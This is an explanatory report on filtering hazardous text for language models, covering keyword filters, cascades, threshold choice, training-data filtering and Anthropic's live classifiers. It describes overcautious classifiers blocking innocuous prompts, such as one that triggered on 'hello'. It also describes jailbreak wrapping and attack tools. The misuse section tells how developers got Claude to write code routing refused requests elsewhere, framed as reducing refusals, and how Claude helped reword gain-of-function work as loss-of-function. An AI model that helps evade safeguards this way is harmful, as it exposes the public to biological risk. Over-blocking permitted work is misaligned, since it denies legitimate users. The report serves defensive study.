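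The team's comparison of its new classifier with Sójka on another dataset is more informative. Sójka is a Polish classifier trained on a smaller set of texts labelled by volunteers. On plain harmful and harmless prompts, the new classifier's F1 was 0.570 and Sójka's was 0.512. On prompts wrapped in role-play or a fictional scenario, the scores were 0.551 and 0.425. Sójka lost 7 points more, though the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.4 to 14.1 points. The artificial instructions may have helped the new classifier, but the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

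### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, people or programs look for texts that the classifier gets wrong, and the developer adds them to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their classifier screened sentences a language model had written to continue a story, and rejected any in which someone was injured. The system generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

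The original classifier, without adversarial training, cut the share of the system's sentences that contained injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003% by using a very strict threshold. At that threshold, it missed 2 of 2,447 sentences with injuries and wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones. These false alarms did little harm because the system could generate another sentence, but a filter can't replace a web page or a user's question in the same way.

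Ziegler and colleagues then collected three kinds of attack: examples that people wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of these, and sentences that people altered using a tool. They trained each new classifier on one more kind than the last. On ordinary sentences, the final classifier let injuries through at a rate of 0.002%, which is too close to 0.003% to distinguish in this test.

The benefit appeared when people attacked the classifiers. They took about twice as long to find each sentence that got past the final classifier as with the original, but they still found them. The final classifier also caught more of the attacks designed for the other classifiers.

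The attackers' tool, which suggested words that would lower the classifier's score, may have mattered more than the training. In an informal trial, one person found a successful attack about every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in 3.5 hours without it. The tool made attacks about ten times faster, while training made them about half as fast. Timing only attackers who lack such a tool could badly overstate how well a classifier resists attack.

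Later work has produced larger reductions with much more training data. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are language models trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about harmful and harmless content. In automatic tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They also increased refusals of real requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. Because these classifiers are language models, the result does not show that a keyword filter would improve as much from similar data.

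For a keyword filter, adversarial training means refitting the weights or adding terms after someone finds a disguise that gets past it. The filter can then recognize a new name for a queen cell, but it still can't distinguish two texts that use the same words the same number of times.

### Replacing word counts with a language model

Replacing the keyword filter with a language model should remove errors that no set of word weights can fix. How much it helps on unfamiliar text depends partly on the training data.

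In *Baszta*, the fine-tuned language model beat logistic regression by only 0.043 on familiar texts and 0.034 on the outside benchmark. The second figure is weak evidence because one of the five categories had only four positive texts in the benchmark and another had 18, so a few classifications could change the average noticeably.

Part of the language model's loss on the benchmark came from its thresholds. It still ranked texts about sex and self-harm well (an earlier version had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94), but gave them much lower probabilities than it gave similar texts in familiar data. Choosing thresholds to suit the benchmark raised the final model's F1 from 0.496 to 0.700, but also made it flag every safe text in a separate test, so the higher score was useless in practice.

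*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) compared simple and richer representations on a harmless task, assigning product codes to descriptions of government purchases. The test set mixed descriptions that had appeared in training with new ones. The table gives accuracy for the most detailed codes.

| Method | California, repeated | California, new | Washington, repeated | Washington, new |
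|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on TF-IDF values | 56.0% | 31.9% | 84.9% | 69.4% |
| Most similar text, by TF-IDF values | 53.0% | 29.2% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| Most similar text, by embeddings | 53.9% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 54.0% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

The second and third methods give each purchase the code of the most similar training text. Replacing TF-IDF values with embeddings narrowed the gap between repeated and new descriptions from 23.8 to 19.1 points in California and from 22.0 to 19.6 in Washington. On new descriptions, the fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than Naive Bayes in California but better than every other method in Washington. The California descriptions were typically about 19 characters long, while Washington's were full product titles, which probably gave the language model more context.

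Some of the errors in California came from the labels. Identical descriptions often had different codes, so no classifier that used only the description could exceed 79.4% accuracy. A hazard filter has the same problem if one reviewer marks a vaccine protocol as hazardous and another marks a copy of it as harmless. A better model won't help when the labels are inconsistent or the text lacks the information needed to tell cases apart.

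General language models don't need to learn the task from the developer's labelled texts. In early 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested how well several of them, and specialised detectors on the market, classified prompts as harmful or harmless. The test set had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones.

The general models did better overall. Some specialised detectors flagged a harmful request when it was part of a jailbreak but not when someone asked it plainly. They also flagged jailbreaks that asked only for a hot chocolate recipe. They had apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks instead of harmful requests. Some of these detectors were built to detect jailbreaks, so their failure on plain requests partly reflects their purpose.

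A larger comparison, *BELLS-O* (2026), tested 19 systems, including 14 general language models, on nine types of disguise. The median general model caught between 80% and 96% of harmful prompts for eight of the types, but only 10% for the ninth.

Combining disguises mainly increased false alarms. With a single technique, the median general model caught 85.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.8% of harmless ones. With three or more, it caught 88.5% but flagged 23.2% of harmless prompts. Few people with an innocent question would disguise it in three ways, so these false alarms may be rare in ordinary use. LLM Guard, one of the specialised detectors, did much worse even with a single technique, flagging 58.9% of harmful prompts and 51.7% of harmless ones.

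### Replace the filter or improve the data?

People who want to replace keyword filters can point to errors that no word weights can fix and to general models' strong results on disguised prompts. They can also cite Chiuseni and colleagues' test on altered text messages, in which a language model held up much better than a word-based classifier.

A richer model gained little on new purchases in California and on the outside benchmark in *Baszta*, which supports the view that the data is at fault. Trying different training settings for early versions of the *Baszta* model changed its score on the outside benchmark by only 0.4 points, while fixing a bug in how the program loaded one dataset's labels raised it by 4.6. Repairs that leave the training data unchanged have often had disappointing results, as with Fomin's seven remedies and the attempt by Tasawong and colleagues to subtract the influence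 of keywords.

These findings are compatible because they involve two different ways of replacing the filter. A language model fine-tuned on the old labelled texts can learn the same shortcuts as the word-count model, because a question mark or a news agency's style still predicts the label. A general model that follows written instructions does not learn those shortcuts from the developer's data, but it can have other weaknesses. Its instructions may also describe the hazard poorly, as Chen and colleagues suspected when a prompted model made their filter less effective.

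Replacing a keyword filter with a language model makes the most sense when the filter has to judge purpose or the meaning of a whole sentence. If the filter mostly misses texts from one kind of source, better training data may be enough. To check, a developer can train a word-count model and a language model on the same texts, then test both on a source left out of training. If only the word-count model does badly, the language model's richer representation of the text is useful.

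If the word-count model and the language model both do badly on texts from one source, the developer can label a few hundred texts from that source, add half to the training data and test on the other half, keeping each author's texts in the same half. If the word-count model improves a lot, that is a reason to collect more such texts before paying to run a language model on everything. If neither model improves, the developer should check whether two reviewers agree on the labels.

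## Choosing the threshold and the filter's place in a larger system

A repaired filter still makes errors, and its threshold determines how many of them are misses and how many are false alarms. The owner can choose the threshold by roughly estimating the harm each kind of error does.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a model gives a text a probability p of being hazardous. If M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, passing the text has an expected cost of p × M and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

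p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01.

The probability has to reflect how common the topic is in the text being filtered. The beekeeping model's constant of −3 assumes one beekeeping text for every 20 harmless ones. In a stream where one text in 1,000 is about beekeeping, the constant should be log (1 ÷ 999), or −6.9. "Light the smoker, open the hive and cut out the queen cell" then scores −2.4 instead of 1.5, and its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.08. An owner who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would still flag it, but an owner who thinks the two errors are equally bad would not.

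This method doesn't work for a blocklist, which produces no probabilities, and works badly for Naive Bayes, whose probabilities are too extreme. The owner can instead measure recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds and add up the losses from errors at each one. The table shows these totals for 100,000 texts, 100 of them hazardous, with the loss from a false alarm set at 1.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if M = 100 | If M = 500 | If M = 10,000 |
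|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,500 | 200,500 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 10 | 1,998 | 2,998 | 6,998 | 101,998 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 2 | 9,990 | 10,190 | 10,990 | 29,990 |

Each threshold results in the least total harm for one of the three values of M. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches 8 more hazardous texts and adds 7,992 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same move would catch 80 more hazardous texts and add 7,920 false alarms, so a miss would need to be only 99 times as bad. Two owners who agree on how bad each error is may therefore need different thresholds if their base rates differ.

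Few owners can say offhand how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They may find it easier to say whether they would turn away 1,000 people with legitimate questions to stop one more dangerous request. Staffing can also limit the choice of threshold. If people have to check every flagged text and can read 2,000 a day, a threshold that flags 10,000 a day will leave most flagged texts unread.

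A missed request can also do more damage when the model behind the filter is more capable, even if the filter hasn't changed. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability after the model built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

### How a cascade works

A cascade lets the owner set a low threshold for a keyword filter without accepting all its false alarms. The keyword filter sends the texts it flags to a more expensive filter, such as a language model, and passes the rest. The cascade blocks a text only if both stages flag it, so

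recall = recall of the keyword stage × recall of the language model on the hazardous texts it receives

With recalls of 98% for the keyword stage and 90% for the language model, the cascade catches about 88% of the hazardous texts (0.98 × 0.90). This product is only an estimate if the developer measured the 90% on all hazardous texts instead of those the keyword stage flags. The difference is small here, because the cascade's recall is then between 88%, if there are no texts that both stages miss, and 90%, if the language model misses every text that the keyword stage misses.

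False positive rates multiply too. If the keyword stage flags 10% of harmless texts and the language model flags 5% of those, the cascade flags 0.5%. In a set of 100,000 texts, 100 of them hazardous, the cascade blocks about 88 hazardous texts and 500 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 15%, compared with 1% for the keyword stage alone. The developer has to measure the language model's 5% rate on harmless texts that the keyword stage has flagged, because these contain the same terms as hazardous texts and are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

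The language model only checks texts that the keyword stage flags, so it can't recover any that the keyword stage misses. Even with a perfect language model, the cascade's recall could not exceed the keyword stage's 98%. If the keyword stage catches only 40% of lecture transcripts, that is also the most the cascade can catch. The keyword stage should therefore have a low threshold, as long as the owner has the budget to run the language model on the extra texts.

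An owner who cannot accept these losses can run both filters on every text and block anything either one flags. If their errors are independent, recall rises to 99.8%, but the false positive rate rises to 14.5% and the language model has to process every text.

### The *Deep Ignorance* cascade

O'Brien and colleagues built a cascade to filter the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main collection, and the rest went straight into the training data. For the second stage, the team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Many documents were too long for it to process at once, so the team split them into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105.

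If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would mean that a miss was 94 times as bad as a false alarm. But about 34% of ModernBERT's training documents were on target, compared with about 11% of the web pages that the blocklist flagged, so its scores are probably too high for those pages. Correcting for the difference raises the ratio to about 380. The team settled on a threshold that removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training, and did not calculate it from how bad each kind of error would be.

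They also made a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the final-phase documents and 0.94% of the main collection. Llama labeled about 1% of the main collection as on target, which is close to the share removed, though the classifier may not have removed the same pages.

The version of the cascade that used the most computation added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. About half of this went on generating artificial training documents for the classifier. Running ModernBERT on the flagged part of the main collection added about 0.22%. Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have processed about 12 times as many documents, which would have added roughly 2.6% if they were equally long.

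With a second stage this small, the team could probably have skipped the blocklist and avoided its misses. A keyword stage saves much more when the second stage is a large model, such as the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Chen and colleagues found too expensive to run on all their data.

### Blocklist or cascade?

O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on data filtered with the blocklist alone and others on data filtered with the cascade. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which contained more science and more question-and-answer text. The table shows scores on two versions of the WMDP-Bio exam, where guessing gives 25%, and the average score on four general tests.

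| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Cascade | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Cascade | Cascade | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Cascade | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on the hazard exam. Their average scores across the exam's two versions were within 1.1 points of each other. With 868 questions in one version and 1,076 in the other, the exam is too small for that difference to show which filter works best.

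Models trained with the cascade in at least the final phase seem to do better on the general tests, mostly because of their scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The model with the blocklist in the main phase and the cascade in the final phase scored 54.1% on it, compared with 47.1% for the unfiltered model. Removing biology papers is unlikely to make a model that much better at completing story passages, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. Without LAMBADA, the five averages range from 58.3% to 59.2%.

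The blocklist did nearly as well as the cascade, although about eight of every nine web pages it removed were harmless. This is possible because wrongly removing a page from training data does so little harm. The blocklist removed about 30 million harmless pages, but more than 370 million pages remained, and many of them probably covered the same topics. The team made up for the lost text by training for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data.

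Removing too much would do more harm when the collection is small or the model is meant to help biologists. The general tests are weak evidence about the harm to a model for biologists, because only a few of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the broadest of these tests, are biological.

### What the filtered models could still do

Filtering the training data gave more durable protection than changing a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the filter was meant to remove, and the models regained the knowledge slowly. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text, but did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazard exam.

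However, the filtered models could still use hazardous text that someone gave them. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstracts in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Similarly, a model that was never trained on a beekeeping manual may still be able to explain one that a user pastes in or that it finds with a search tool.

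Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to answer from the abstracts, so it complements filtering. No combination of methods withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. A developer who runs the model as a service can benefit from its ability to use supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

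A document filter has to keep or remove a whole novel even if only one page explains how to open a hive. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens, in their case medical ones. In one version, the model processed the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They also labelled whole phrases as medical, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". A keyword filter that blanked out only its listed terms would turn the beekeeping instruction into "Light the …, open the … and cut out the …", which still gives the order of the steps.

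The method worked better in larger models. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with whole documents removed. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford also studied how accurate the classifier has to be. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Further increases did less additional damage.

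A lower threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford trained models on data with increasing shares of tokens removed. A very low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left. The crude blocklist worked for the same reason. But heavy filtering also made the models worse at everything. The largest models had 521 million parameters, so the method's success in much larger models is a projection.

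Rathi and Radford found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens than those trained on token labels. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels outperformed it, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak classifier that supplied its labels. A team with a rough keyword filter might therefore get better results by training a token classifier on the filter's labels, although the weak classifiers in this test were small language models, not keyword lists.

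### Classifiers in running services

Filtering training data can't stop a user from supplying a hazardous text, so developers also filter requests to a running service. Anthropic does this with classifiers, not word lists, and trains them on examples based on written rules. For the August 2026 update, it rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier.

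The company also describes a safety margin of very probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, which is the same as setting a low threshold. Anthropic says that without the very broad classifier it used at launch, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. The delay would also have kept the model from legitimate users, including those who never ask about biology.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the model and the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and its counterpart for Fable 5 describe these responses:

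| Model | Type of request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity, much dual-use biology | Switches to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | May switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocks the request |

Switching to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. If an owner thinks a switch is a fifth as bad as a refusal, the break-even ratio of 999 in the threshold example falls to about 200, which justifies a lower threshold. But a correct flag also gives less protection, because the weaker model may still help with a dangerous request. Switching is acceptable only if the weaker model's best answer is not too dangerous.

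The classifiers check everything the model processes, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The original request stays in the conversation after the switch, so returning to the stronger model may trigger the classifiers again.

Anthropic publishes no false positive rates for these classifiers on that page, but its billing rules give some indication of which are lowest. To discourage coordinated attacks, it charges for some requests that a classifier stops before the model has answered. The company says it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates for this charge, which include biology but not cybersecurity. It also tells users of Fable 5 to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity work and does not recommend the model for professional biology research.

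Some users have complained about much stranger errors. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that the classifier triggered at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". An error like this is much harder to explain in a trained classifier than in a blocklist.

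Complaints are useful for finding errors but not for estimating their rate. A service with millions of users will receive many complaints even if it wrongly blocks only a small share of those users.

### When the text does not reveal the purpose

A better classifier can distinguish a museum notice from a manual, but it can't distinguish between two people who send the same request for different reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The company does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

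In one case, the classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus spread more easily. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators then found that the requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers and hid their location. The platform's developers later changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead. They got Claude to write much of the code for this change by describing the task as reducing excessive refusals.

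Claude later helped the project edit documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. A word-based filter trained to recognize gain-of-function terms would have found fewer of them in these documents, though the research had not changed.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models about adapting a bird flu virus to mammals. The stronger models had stricter classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models provided only limited help, so the classifiers reduced the harm even though they didn't stop the work. The case also shows why an owner has to consider every model a user could switch to.

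The other three cases got past the classifier without special wording. One user had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application proposed to find out which genes help a family of viruses evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The other two researchers were redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of this through by design, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

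Much of the evidence that worried Anthropic came from outside the requests themselves: concealed locations, randomly generated email addresses, shared accounts and links to particular institutions. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research, and that access to the strongest biology models should depend on who the user is. It already offers verification programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity specialists. These can reduce false alarms for legitimate users, but they exclude legitimate researchers who can't get verified.

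The five cases can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and could include only cases it had found. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A keyword filter can still be useful in a larger system, for example by selecting requests for a language model to check. But adding more terms to the filter will not reveal what a user intends.

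### Keeping the filter up to date

The filter's owner first has to make sure that all traffic reaches it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time.

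Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the model's recall, and the check came too late to block anything. A filter's owner can detect such a failure much sooner by regularly sending a few known test texts through every route into the service and confirming that the filter flags them.

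The owner then samples both flagged and unflagged texts. Flagged texts show which terms cause false alarms, and unflagged texts show what the filter missed, although misses are hard to find when hazardous texts are rare. In a cascade, the owner can send the language model a random 1% of the texts that the keyword stage did not flag. If the service in the cascade example receives 100,000 texts a day, this adds about 900 texts to the roughly 10,000 that the language model already processes.

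With keyword recall at 98%, this check would find a missed text about once every two months. If new terminology cut recall to 60%, the check would find one about every three days. At a false positive rate of 5%, someone would also have to review about 45 harmless texts a day. Two confirmed misses in a week would be a reasonable trigger for updating the term list. The owner can look for words that are common in the missed texts and rare elsewhere, and test each one on harmless texts before adding it.

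Other changes should trigger a review, such as a new language, a new group of users, a more capable model or a sudden shift in the share of texts that the filter flags. A fall in that share, for example, could mean that users have adopted new words or that a university term has ended, so the owner has to read a sample of texts before changing the filter.

OpenAI's early work on moderation shows how much the training data may need to change once a service is running. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested language-model classifiers for sexual, hateful and other unwanted content on real requests to the company's service. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

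| Training data | Sexual | Hateful | Violent | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.326 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 texts from the service | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.453 | 0.621 |

The texts from the service helped far more than a slightly larger number of synthetic ones, so the gain did not come just from having more data. Markov and colleagues note that requests to the service were usually much longer than the public texts and often contained worked examples for the model to follow.

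Collecting these texts by labelling random requests would have been slow, because only 3.4% of the requests contained anything unwanted. The team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. In each round of one experiment, the classifier scored 500,000 requests and the team selected about 2,000, some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the selected texts contained unwanted content. The share containing threats against groups of people rose from 0.03% to 0.67%.

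As with sampling by score band, the owner of a keyword filter should choose texts by a language model's scores, not the filter's own. The owner also has to keep the random part of the selection, because only that part lets them estimate recall in the whole stream.

Labels also have to be maintained. Markov and colleagues regularly split their training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a random sample of the texts on which the classifier disagreed with the existing label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the disputed texts. The same procedure can help after an owner changes the definition of the hazard, because the disagreements will often include old labels that don't fit the new definition.
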